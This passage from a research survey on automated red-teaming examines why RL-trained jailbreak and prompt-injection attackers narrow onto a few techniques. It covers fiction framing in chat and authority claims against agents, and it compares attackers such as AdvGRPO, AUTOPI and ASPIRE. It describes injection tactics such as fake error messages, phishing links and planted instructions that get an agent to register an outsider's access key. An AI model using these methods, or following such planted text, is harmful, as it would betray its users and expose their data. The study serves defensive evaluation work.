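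The penalty also can't add variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) shows that options with equal rewards keep their starting proportions, so an attacker that rarely used one of two equally good styles before training will still rarely use it afterwards.

Reversing the KL divergence adds a much larger penalty for abandoning a style altogether. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that this version also fails if the gap in success is large relative to β. Its formula gives odds of about 40 to 1 in the example at β = 0.005. These odds are far below 485 million to 1, but still only one attack in 41 would use the weaker style.

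The formula describes where perfect training would end up if success rates stayed fixed and the model could represent any mix of styles. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, and the attacker learns nothing about styles it never tries, so training may narrow the attacker less than the formula implies. It may instead narrow the attacker more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a language model can easily learn to write one successful text, token by token, but has trouble matching the ideal spread over all successful texts. The paper therefore makes the qualitative prediction that training with a small β tends towards a few texts.

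### How GRPO computes advantages

All the attackers in this section learned through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like Yin and colleagues' training, it compares attacks within a group written for the same request. An attack *i* with reward *r*ᵢ has the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (σ + η),

where *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes the tokens of attacks with positive advantages more likely and those of attacks with negative advantages less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to keep pushing once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value at the start of the update.

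With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a lone success in a group of 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. If 12 of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure has an advantage of −1.7. Training therefore strongly reinforces an early lucky success, whatever its style. Later in training, when most attempts succeed, each failure affects the update more than each success does.

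In the two-style example, an even mix gives the 60% style an average advantage of about +0.10 and the 50% style about −0.10. As the better style takes over, the group's average success rate approaches 60%, so the better style's advantage shrinks towards zero and the other's falls to about −0.20. GRPO ends up suppressing a style that works half the time because another works slightly more often.

Dividing by σ also weakens the KL penalty. Near a 50% success rate, σ is about 0.5, so the division roughly doubles the reward gap between the two styles, which has the same effect as halving β. At β = 0.1, the odds would then be about 7 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1.

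### AdvGRPO's attackers

In the Microsoft study *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AdvGRPO, their GRPO-based method, to train attackers. The attackers sent chat messages meant to get harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their reward was based on a judge model's grades rather than only on whether the attack succeeded. The judge graded how harmful and detailed the reply was, and separately graded the attack for coherence, faithfulness to the goal and adherence to the strategy instructions in its prompt.

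AdvGRPO training greatly raised the attack success rate, the usual measure. With a single message, an attacker built on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 23.3% of held-out AdvBench requests before training and 79.1% afterwards. With several turns, the rate rose from 59.1% to 90.0%. The multi-turn attacker also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it hadn't trained against. Attackers built on models that had lost their refusals through other fine-tuning, but hadn't been trained to attack, reached 55% at most. AdvGRPO must therefore have taught its attackers more than willingness to attack.

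The attackers learned, in large part, to frame requests as fiction. In the samples that Bullwinkel and colleagues read, the single-turn attacker almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel, whether the goal was identity theft or a fake news story. They trained this attacker against a fixed GPT-4.1, so the narrowing didn't require a defender that adapts. They didn't report diversity scores for the untrained attacker, so it's unclear how much variety the training removed.

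### Tava's measurement

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of diversity against an untrained baseline. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The attacker's prompt included a harmful request from AdvBench (a "behaviour") and described the task as an authorised safety evaluation. It suggested no strategies, so the attacker had to choose its own.

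For each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 behaviours, the defender answered them, and a classifier judged the answers. The attacker's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a KL weight of 0.005. After every second attacker update, the defender trained on pairs of answers, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given. It also trained on harmless requests so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Tava ran this three times with different random seeds. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, and the three runs produced 110,592 training attacks.

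To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other behaviours after every update. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares the spread of these attacks with that of the untrained attacker's:

ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*_*b*(*u*) / Σ *d*_*b*(0), summed over behaviours *b*,

where *d*_*b*(*u*) is the mean pairwise cosine distance between the attacks on behaviour *b* after *u* updates. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker has kept all its original spread, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter. Because ADR only compares attacks on the same behaviour, differences between the requests don't inflate it.

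Before training, Tava set a criterion for calling an attacker less diverse. ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker had to remain effective, meaning that the success rate of its first attempts had to rise by at least ten percentage points. Tava measured success against the original defender so that changes in the defender wouldn't affect the results.

| Run | ADR, 8 updates | ADR, 16 updates | ADR, 24 updates | Length-matched ADR, 24 updates | First-attempt success, untrained → 24 updates |
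|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 24 updates. The attackers' spread fell by 37% to 39%, while first-attempt success rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

Diversity fell unevenly. In the first run, ADR jumped to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. Noise is a more likely explanation for these jumps than a shift from one dominant style to another, because early updates were erratic and the three runs differed most at the start. An attacker making such a shift should pass through a varied mixture of styles, but one or two updates looks too short for that. Later reversals were smaller, such as a recovery from 0.66 to 0.83 in the first run.

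These swings make the stopping point important. Tava ended training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three intervals were below 0.75 at update 22. Stopping when the results look favourable makes confidence intervals too optimistic. The final measurement used fresh samples, but 47% to 74% of their texts also appeared in the samples from the preceding checkpoint, so it was hardly an independent check. Diversity fell for at least 22 of the 25 comparable behaviours in every run, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but the exact size of the loss is less certain.

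Increased attack length accounts for some of the measured loss of diversity. Longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training, and average length grew by 16% in one run and roughly doubled in the other two. Tava therefore also compared attacks within bands of similar length. Length-matched ADR was 0.68 to 0.72, a loss of about 30%. All three intervals were below 1 but extended above 0.75, so none of the runs would have met the criterion on this measure.

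### Loss of spread and loss of strategy

Tava also assigned each successful training attack to the closest of seven families of strategy. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Over the same period, requests to change the format of the content, such as by translating or summarising it, fell from 53% to 16%. False claims of authority never exceeded 2.8% of successes in an update and had almost vanished by the end.

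The three runs had nearly the same ADR but very different mixes of strategy. In the first run, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes at the last update. In the third, it made up 32%, invented backstories made up 30%, and most of the rest was split between format changes and attempts to override earlier instructions. By the entropy measure, the first run ended with about two effective families and the third with around four. An attacker with an ADR near 0.6 can therefore have collapsed onto one strategy, or it can still use a fairly even mix but execute each strategy more uniformly.

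These labels come from the same encoder as ADR, and no person has checked them. They are also coarse, because an attack that combines several strategies gets only one label and every kind of fiction counts as the same family.

### Where the narrowing starts

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) investigated why the attacker narrows. One possible cause was that the defender learns to block most of the attacker's methods, leaving few that still work. Tava compared three versions of the experiment: one with the defender updated as before, one with the defender frozen, and one with the defender updated but the attacker's learning rate halved.

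| | Defender updated | Defender frozen | Defender updated, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of all attacks that succeed, 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Updating the defender instead of freezing it delayed the attacker's narrowing by about six attacker updates, which is the opposite of what that explanation predicts. By update 24, the difference between the two versions had shrunk to 0.03, well within the margin of error.

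The delay is less certain than the convergence, because Tava ran each version only once. The first two versions were trained the same way until the first defender update, but their ADRs already differed by 0.16 before it, after two attacker updates. However, the frozen version's ADR after 12 updates was three standard deviations below the average of four runs with updated defenders. Each defender update took only about 12 optimisation steps, so stronger defender training might have a different effect.

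Halving the learning rate mostly slowed training down. When 50% to 60% of its attacks succeeded, the attacker with the lower learning rate had an average ADR of 0.71, between the frozen version's 0.64 and the updated version's 0.87. Smaller steps therefore don't seem to add much diversity at a given level of success.

Tava also ruled out an artefact of the training procedure. Each update used a random selection of at most 512 attacks with non-zero advantages, but these were about as diverse as the full set. A few very large early updates might have contributed to the narrowing, but they can't be the main cause, because the version with the halved learning rate had no such updates for most of its run and still lost almost 30% of its spread.

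The remaining possible cause is the reward. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates in the three original runs. In the new experiments, an attack succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often if its nearest neighbour from the previous round had succeeded. This difference was about the same in all three versions, including the one with a frozen defender.

The clearest evidence comes from the first four words of each attack. In the version with an updated defender, the most common opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks during rounds 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% during rounds 21 to 24. Attacks with that opening had only a moderate advantage late in training, succeeding 62% of the time compared with 52% for the others. These rates are close to the 60% and 50% in the worked example.

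The advantages also followed the predicted pattern. From rounds 9 to 14, attacks with the common opening had average advantages of +0.07 to +0.28. By round 17 their average was near zero, and over the next few rounds the alternatives averaged −0.12 to −0.18. Training was therefore making the alternatives less likely, although they worked about half the time.

A measure based on repeated phrases would not have detected any of this. The overlap in three-word sequences between attacks on the same behaviour hardly changed, because only the openings converged.

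The causal explanation is not fully established. Tava didn't measure whether an update made a particular successful attack more likely, or try changing the reward. In the three original runs, a family's over-representation among successes barely predicted its growth in the next round. It is also unknown why fiction succeeded more often. It might exploit a real weakness in Phi-4-mini, or the classifier might be more likely to label fictional answers as harmful, in which case the attacker would have narrowed to fiction because of a bias in the classifier.

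### Why more random wording doesn't help

A common remedy for this kind of collapse is to keep the attacker's word choice unpredictable. Token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, tends to fall during training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping it high.

The first method was an entropy bonus adapted from *PISmith* (2026), which describes a trained prompt-injection attacker. The bonus applied only when average entropy fell below a threshold, and it grew when the attacker was performing poorly. Bullwinkel and colleagues restricted it to the first five tokens, where they expected the attacker's strategy to be determined. The other method, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy and rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained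 three attackers for 200 steps each, and the attackers differed only in how they handled entropy.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO kept entropy stable, but the attacker still wrote about thrillers. The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. Even a small increase in its maximum weight, from 0.1 to 0.15, made the attacker incoherent.

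Token entropy is a poor proxy for variety of strategy because much of it can come from word choice. Suppose one attacker always uses the same fictional framing but picks evenly among eight interchangeable words at each of 50 positions. Its entropy is ln 8, or about 2.1 per token. A second attacker picks evenly among 20 fixed 50-token texts, each using a different technique. Its entropy is ln 20 in total, or about 0.06 per token. The first attacker scores about 35 times higher with a single technique. Restricting the entropy bonus to the opening reduces this problem, but an attacker can still collect it by rewording the start of the same story.

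Samples from the attacker with the bonus included documentaries, screenplays, training courses and a security consultancy. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard these as surface variation because they all place the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. In PIAtlas, most of them would fall under one class, scenario framing, but under more than one technique, so the bonus may have added techniques without adding a class.

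*PISmith* points out that the KL penalty rewards entropy but also holds the attacker close to a general-purpose model with little knowledge of attacking. In Tava's runs, the untrained attacker succeeded on its first attempt at no more than one of the 26 behaviours, so strengthening the penalty would have preserved mostly failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attackers need a reward for new strategies, or explicit instructions to use different ones.

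### A study where success and diversity rose together

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, found a more favourable relationship between success and diversity. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to attack other models for a range of goals, such as getting them to write malware. On goals included in training, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse successful attacks, though the untrained model was slightly more diverse than the best of them.

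The KL weight was only 0.001, a fifth of Tava's, so the simple formula would predict an even more severe collapse. The prompts are the likely reason it didn't happen. Each one gave the attacker a specific example of a goal and a way of disguising the request, both generated by another model. GRPO compares attacks written for the same prompt. In Tava's experiment, all the attacker's styles competed within each group, so the best could displace the rest. Here, every attack in a group was assigned the same disguise, so an attacker that followed its instructions had much less opportunity to drop one disguise for another.

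An earlier version of the project fits this explanation. Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on one goal and used an automatic detector to reward it. Its attacks were simpler and exploited the detector more often. For example, the malware detector only checked whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described script.

The correlation between success and diversity is weak evidence that training can broaden an attacker. It comes from a few models trained against different targets, with one run each, and doesn't track one attacker over time. The diversity measure also pools attacks on different examples of the same goal, so some of the variety comes from the prompts. The comparison with the untrained model is more relevant to whether training narrows an attacker. Diversity fell after training, as it did in Tava's study, but by much less.

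### From chat to agents

All of these experiments used attackers with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them in chat, where success means getting a model to write something harmful. No attacker had to plant text in an email or steer an agent through its tools. Tava's two studies also used the same attacker, defender, judge and benchmark.

The preference for fiction is the finding least likely to carry over from chatbots to agents. A story can get a chatbot to write something it would normally refuse, but an agent that treats a planted instruction as part of a story is unlikely to transfer money because of it. And if a program checks whether the transfer happened, a classifier's bias toward fiction can't help the attacker, which removes one possible source of fiction's higher success rate.

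Narrowing could be faster or slower, and more or less complete, depending on the attacker model and the target. A larger attacker model may start with more techniques that work, but it may also identify the best one sooner. Against a robust target, only one or two techniques may work at all, which would leave the attacker little choice. The optimisation argument applies to attackers of any size, trained against chat models or agents, wherever success is the only reward and one style works slightly better than the others.

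## How concentrated attacks on agents are

Attackers trained in chat drifted towards fiction, while attackers aimed at agents most often claim authority. The latter also settle on a few techniques, some of them without any training. The most detailed evidence comes from AUTOPI, in which Damianakis and Psounis ran several kinds of attacker against the same targets and labelled the successful attacks with PIATLAS, their list of 34 techniques.

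Their main test used AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They also attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust Anthropic model, in 97 AgentDojo scenarios, one for each user task, with a randomly chosen attacker's goal. The third test targeted Qwen again, using IPI Arena, 41 scenarios released from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. These cover tool use, coding and operating a desktop computer, and each starts partway through a conversation.

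### The rival attackers

Climbing the Hill, the attacker from Yin and colleagues' paper of that name, is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning against three OpenAI models in turn: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Yin and colleagues moved to a new target only if the attacker already succeeded against it now and then, because an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. When they started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the attacker's ASR@10 against Luna ended at 1.4% instead of 87.5%. AgentDojo and Qwen3.6-35B were both new to the attacker when Damianakis and Psounis tested it, since it had trained only against OpenAI models and only on GitHub tasks from another benchmark, AgentDyn.

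PIMiner, by Wang and colleagues, learns by adding to a library of strategies rather than by changing its model's weights. For each scenario, it loads up to three strategy files and a summary of what has worked on other scenarios in the same run. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the library and summary together raised the average success rate by 19.8% with one attacker model and 17.8% with another. The library and summary both carry successful methods from one scenario to the next, so they probably also make the attacks more alike. Damianakis and Psounis built the library on AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, so PIMiner had already learned from both before the main test.

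AutoDojo involves no training. It starts from existing attacks and revises whichever score best. Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so AutoDojo searches for a single text that works across many user requests and scores each injection by how many it succeeds on. AUTOPI, by contrast, is given the user's request and writes new text for every scenario. This difference probably lowers AutoDojo's success rate, and it certainly reduces the need for varied texts.

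PIMiner and AutoDojo used Qwen3.6-35B to write their attacks, as AUTOPI did. Their developers had used stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using the same attacker model makes this a better test of the search methods, but PIMiner and AutoDojo might score higher with their original models than they do below.

### How AUTOPI searches

AUTOPI can try a fixed injection, called the seed, before it writes its own. On AgentDojo, the seed is the benchmark's standard injection. If the seed fails, a language model called the generator works through the 132 sub-techniques in AUTOPI's copy of PIATLAS and writes one short line for each. The generator is given a definition of the sub-technique, usually with an example, and the document where the line will appear. Damianakis and Psounis put the sub-techniques they considered most promising first, mainly those that fake the source of a text,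 and put obfuscation near the end.

In one Slack scenario, the user wants an article summarised and sent to a colleague, and the attacker wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link. The seventh attempt succeeded by using a fake error message on the article's page.

If the whole sweep fails, AUTOPI revisits the failed lines. A judge model reads the record of an episode and identifies why the attack failed, for example because the agent treated the text as data. The generator then writes up to three variants that use the same sub-technique from a different angle. AUTOPI stops at the first success, but it can make up to 529 attempts at a scenario (one seed, 132 lines and 396 variants).

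Damianakis and Psounis also tested a seed-exploiting version, which doesn't use the list and rewrites the seed up to 600 times. Both versions use the same generator, judge and target, and neither is trained, so most of the difference between their results comes from the search strategy.

### Success and coverage on AgentDojo

| Attacker | ASR, all scenarios | ASR without workspace | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
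|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed injection | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoDojo | not run | 62.2% | 21 | 38 |
| AUTOPI, seed-exploiting | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 | 35 |
| AUTOPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 | 78 |

ASR here is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke at least once. AutoDojo doesn't support AgentDojo's office workspace, which holds 560 of the 949 scenarios and is the hardest of the four environments, so the table also gives ASR without it.

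ASR and coverage come from tests with different compute budgets. For ASR, the limit for each attacker, including any training, was the amount of compute AUTOPI's full sweep used on the benchmark. This allowed PIMiner 32 attempts per scenario and Climbing the Hill 41. AutoDojo used about three times its share, so its ASR is an upper bound. Coverage comes from a longer limit test, in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had 100 attempts each and their ASRs rose to 65.4% and 87.4%. The smaller ASR budgets therefore can't explain why these two attackers covered fewer techniques.

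In the limit test, Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but covered ten fewer techniques. A shortened sweep, which tried each sub-technique once, covered 26 techniques with 230 successes, while Climbing the Hill covered 21 with 788 labelled successes.

Coverage counts only the first success in each scenario, because AUTOPI stops there. Damianakis and Psounis point out that this can only understate what a longer sweep would cover. It may also miss some of the techniques used by the attacker in Climbing the Hill. That attacker broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, so its first success in a scenario will tend to show its most common style, and any rarer techniques in its later samples aren't counted. AUTOPI is designed to switch to another sub-technique when a line of attack fails, which spreads its first successes across sub-techniques.

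The full sweep succeeded with six techniques that none of the three rivals did, including encoding, switching language and fiction. The rivals succeeded with three that the sweep didn't, which were fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal. Together, the sweep and its rivals succeeded with all 34 techniques, so most of the techniques each attacker missed can work against Qwen. A few of the 34 may be included only because a single success was mislabeled, but a developer who relied on Climbing the Hill would still have missed about a dozen working techniques, even though it broke 87% of the scenarios.

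### What the successes have in common

A list of covered techniques doesn't show how strongly the attackers favour some of them, because a technique appears on the list whether it succeeded once or hundreds of times. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes contain a claim of authority, often because they present the attacker's goal as a step in the user's own task, and 95% contain an argument that the agent is obliged to comply. PIMiner's three most common techniques occur in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes, and AutoDojo has five techniques that each occur in at least 76% of its successes. In AUTOPI's full sweep, no technique occurs in more than 72% of successes.

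Comparing successful attacks in pairs gives the same ordering. The mean Jaccard distance between the two attacks' sets of techniques was 0.33 for Climbing the Hill, 0.45 for AutoDojo, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.75 for the full sweep. The sweep's figure is higher partly because its lines are short and so have fewer labels.

Scenario framing, the class that includes fiction, was very rare among successful attacks. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had one such success each, AutoDojo had none, and the full sweep had 16 out of roughly 400. As expected, fiction seems to be much less effective against agents than against chatbots.

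*Climbing the Hill* trained its attacker with the method from *PISmith*, including the entropy bonus. Despite the bonus, nearly all the attacker's successes share one technique. It is unclear how much of this narrowness came from training, because the untrained model had no successes against Luna or Terra on AgentDojo to compare with. Bullwinkel and colleagues' chat attacker was similarly narrow, keeping to fictional or professional settings after they added a version of the same bonus.

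An attacker that uses few techniques can still be useful against many targets. Without further training, the final attacker from Climbing the Hill succeeded in between 21.8% and 95.4% of AgentDyn's scenarios within ten attempts against six models it had not encountered before, from Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that its skill transfers. If its success on AgentDyn also came from the authority claims it uses on AgentDojo, then the six models share a weakness, and breaking all six reveals few new techniques.

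### How secure the ranking is

At the equal sample size described earlier, AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner is smaller than in the table, at 2.5 techniques. AutoDojo covers 18.9 techniques and Climbing the Hill covers 16.5. The seed-exploiting version covers only 14.9, so this untrained search is narrower than the attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

The sample also includes many successful injections that AUTOPI didn't write. AUTOPI first tries AgentDojo's fixed injection, which succeeds in 98 scenarios, so those scenarios all add the same text to its successes. When Damianakis and Psounis excluded those scenarios and compared 132 successes from each attacker, the full sweep covered 26.0 techniques and PIMiner covered 20.8.

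The embedding comparison, which doesn't depend on AUTOPI's own taxonomy, is closer. Over all scenarios, the full sweep and PIMiner both have a Vendi score of 9.7 with the main encoder. With the second encoder, PIMiner scores 13.9 and the full sweep no more than 11.8. The full sweep leads with both encoders only when scenarios where the fixed injection succeeds are excluded. These results support the view that AUTOPI's attacks differ in more than their labels, but not that they are much more diverse than PIMiner's.

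The evidence from Haiku 5.5 is much weaker. The full sweep broke six of the 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill five each, and AutoDojo four of the 57 it could run. AUTOPI's abstract describes this as an ASR 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is one or two scenarios. The difference in coverage also depends on very few successes. The fixed injection alone broke four scenarios with five techniques, while the full sweep covered nine techniques, so its two additional successes probably account for the other four techniques. The number of attempts also varied widely, from 30 for AutoDojo to 529 for the full sweep.

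On IPI Arena, the order reverses. PIMiner broke 16 of the 41 scenarios, Climbing the Hill broke 15, and the full sweep broke 14. PIMiner's library was built partly from 20 of those scenarios, and on the other 21, the full sweep broke ten and PIMiner nine. But in samples of eight successes, PIMiner covers almost twice as many techniques as the full sweep, and Climbing the Hill also covers more than the full sweep, with 13.5.

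Small samples explain much of this reversal, because they favour attackers that combine techniques, as PIMiner does. When Damianakis and Psounis cut the AgentDojo results to eight successes, PIMiner led there as well, and the full sweep overtook its rivals only once there were 60 successes. The generator also did worse on IPI Arena, where it refused some of the attackers' goals and produced no usable line for 24% of the sweep's attempts. The results don't show whether AUTOPI would catch up on a larger version of IPI Arena.

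### ASPIRE's count of vulnerabilities

AUTOPI searches only for ways to write an injection, and the benchmark supplies the goal, the user's request and the place for the text. ASPIRE, the system from He and colleagues, also searches over consequences and places, and its count of unique vulnerabilities includes both. It is therefore a second test of whether repeated success narrows a search, where narrowing includes finding fewer consequences and places.

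ASPIRE first reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and notes where outsiders could plant text, which tools would read it and which could do damage. Two prompted models, called experts, then propose tests over eight rounds. The Explore expert looks for consequences that no test has achieved yet, while the Exploit expert revises tests that nearly succeeded and checks whether a known vulnerability also works with another method or in another place. Each expert proposes up to eight tests a round, so a run has at most 128. After each test, ASPIRE records how far the planted text got, for example whether the agent read it but ignored it, or planned the action but never carried it out.

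In one GitHub test, the agent registered an outsider's access key because the planted text presented the key as part of an automated deployment. The outsider would have kept access to the private repositories after the episode ended. A list of writing techniques does not capture such differences in harm.

He and colleagues tested each expert alone, with Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash as both attacker and target.

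| | Share of tests that succeed | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting alone had a success rate 5.5 percentage points higher than exploring alone but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. It could develop only the candidates from ASPIRE's first look at the tools. Using both experts gave the highest success rate and found the most vulnerabilities. If each expert kept its quota of eight tests a round, the combined version ran twice as many tests as either expert alone. The extra tests would help it find more vulnerabilities but wouldn't by themselves raise its success rate.

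These percentages are shares of individual tests, so they aren't comparable with AUTOPI's shares of scenarios. The columns may not match exactly either, because the 52.4% is for AgentDojo alone (the AgentDyn figure is 37.8%), while the 96 vulnerabilities seem to come from both benchmarks.

Those 96 vulnerabilities involve 43 consequences and six injection methods. The normalised entropy of the methods was 0.775, equivalent to about four equally common methods if those six were the whole list. ASPIRE's attacks therefore vary mostly in what they make agents do and where they plant the text. He and colleagues report successful attacks through 60 of the 61 tools that read outside content. Their attacks covered a smaller share of the tools that take actions: 25 of 27 on AgentDojo and 27 of 63 on AgentDyn, where dangerous actions often require several earlier steps.

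The choice of attacker model changed the variety of consequences far more than the variety of methods. Entropy over consequences was 0.903 with Gemini-3.7-Flash, 0.874 with GPT-5.6-Luna, 0.770 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.593 with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Entropy over methods was between 0.765 and 0.794 for all four. He et al. call the Flash-Lite result mode collapse and associate it with smaller models. Flash-Lite also had the highest success rate of the four on AgentDyn, at 42.3%, so a developer who chose by that rate would have picked the attacker with the narrowest range of consequences. But on AgentDojo, Gemini-3.7-Flash, which had the widest range, succeeded twice as often as Flash-Lite.

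### Whether ASPIRE's rivals had the same task

He and colleagues also compared ASPIRE with a free-form attacker agent and two published search systems, AgentXploit and VeriGrey. None of the three succeeded in more than 0.7% of tests against Gemini-3.7-Flash, while ASPIRE reached 54.1% in its best setting. They conclude that refining attack text for fixed tasks is no longer enough against current agents.

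The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the rival methods had to attack the benchmark's own user requests, whereas ASPIRE wrote both the requests and the injections. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to review a schedule and handle any follow-ups. This gives the agent a reason to follow instructions in the calendar, which contains the injection.

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each leaves to outside content. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's fixed injection succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the action itself open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. The gap was similar for Gemini-2.5-Flash. ASPIRE could also choose which consequences to aim for, and so avoid goals that the target resisted.

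Some evidence supports He and colleagues. VeriGrey succeeded 67.8% of the time on AgentDojo against the older Gemini-2.5-Flash, by a slightly different measure, so the system works and the newer target is harder. When they removed ASPIRE's map of possible routes through the agent's tools, its success rate fell to 0.0% in all seven environments. If that version still wrote its own user requests, an easy request can't be enough on its own. But the zeros might also mean that the rest of ASPIRE can't function without the map, since the experts are instructed to tie new proposals to routes on it.

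Yin and colleagues' results suggest that attacks can succeed even when the tasks are fixed. Using AgentDyn's own requests and goals, Climbing the Hill broke 21.8% of scenarios within ten attempts against Gemini-3.6-Flash, an earlier model in the same line, while the same attacker broke none before training. The rivals' near-zero scores may therefore reflect their weakness as much as the kind of search they do. Giving the rivals ASPIRE's requests and goals, or restricting ASPIRE to the benchmark's, would separate these two explanations.

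### Whether high success must cost coverage

Automated attackers can settle on a narrow range of attacks even without training. AutoDojo and the seed-exploiting version of AUTOPI never change a model's weights, yet both keep returning to what has already scored well. At least one of the seed's techniques remains in 99% of the seed-exploiting version's successful attacks. A search loop stores this preference in a leaderboard or a starting text instead of in the model itself, as reinforcement learning does.

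In the full sweep, the same untrained Qwen model wrote successful attacks with 31 techniques when AUTOPI asked for each sub-technique by name, so the concentration isn't a limit of the model. ASPIRE's experts likewise found many more vulnerabilities when one of them had instructions to look for new ones.

Success and coverage conflicted when AUTOPI had a strong seed. With 529 attempts per scenario on AgentDojo, exploiting the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the full sweep broke 42.9% using 31. AgentDojo's fixed injection already suits its scenarios, so rewriting it again is usually more likely to succeed than trying an unrelated technique.

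The same seed broke none of IPI Arena's scenarios, and the conflict disappeared there. Over 529 attempts, exploiting the seed broke 12 scenarios and the full sweep broke 14. The full sweep also used more techniques at equal sample size (8.8 against 7.4). The two-scenario margin is small, but the direction makes sense because an attacker without a good starting point has to try different things before it finds anything worth repeating. ASPIRE's two experts depend on each other in a similar way, since exploration finds the vulnerabilities that exploitation then develops.

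A developer can also run both the seed-exploiting version and the full sweep. On AgentDojo, this broke 70.6% of scenarios and covered 32 techniques, using 1.75 times the computation of the full sweep alone. Once one attack has succeeded in a scenario, a second success by a different technique doesn't change scenario-level ASR, so an attacker scored on that metric has no reason to try other techniques there.

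## What additional attempts add

Repeated attempts at the same scenarios can break ones that earlier attempts did not, and they can also succeed with techniques that had not worked before. Separate curves track these two gains as the number of attempts grows. The ASR@*k* curve shows the share of scenarios broken within *k* attempts, and the discovery curve shows how many techniques have succeeded at least once so far.

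### Two curves

Damianakis and Psounis tested AUTOPI against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. The seed-exploiting version, which rewrites one known injection, had succeeded with 20 techniques by the 100th attempt per scenario. It then made up to 501 more attempts at each scenario it had not yet broken. No new technique succeeded in those attempts, but the last 72 attempts per scenario broke about 11 more scenarios.

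The full sweep, which works through the list of sub-techniques, had reached 24 techniques by attempt 100, 26 by attempt 133 and 31 by attempt 529. Part of this growth comes from the schedule, because at attempt 100 the sweep had not yet reached the last 33 items on its list, many of them forms of obfuscation. It had finished the list by attempt 133, so the last five techniques came from reworking lines of attack that had failed.

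A discovery curve tends to flatten before ASR does, because a technique can be tried in every scenario. Making 100 attempts at each of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios takes up to 94,900 runs of the agent. If an attacker uses a technique in one run in a thousand, and it works one time in ten, it will succeed about nine times in 94,900 runs. But only the 100 attempts at a given scenario can break it. If each has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that any of them succeeds is less than 10%.

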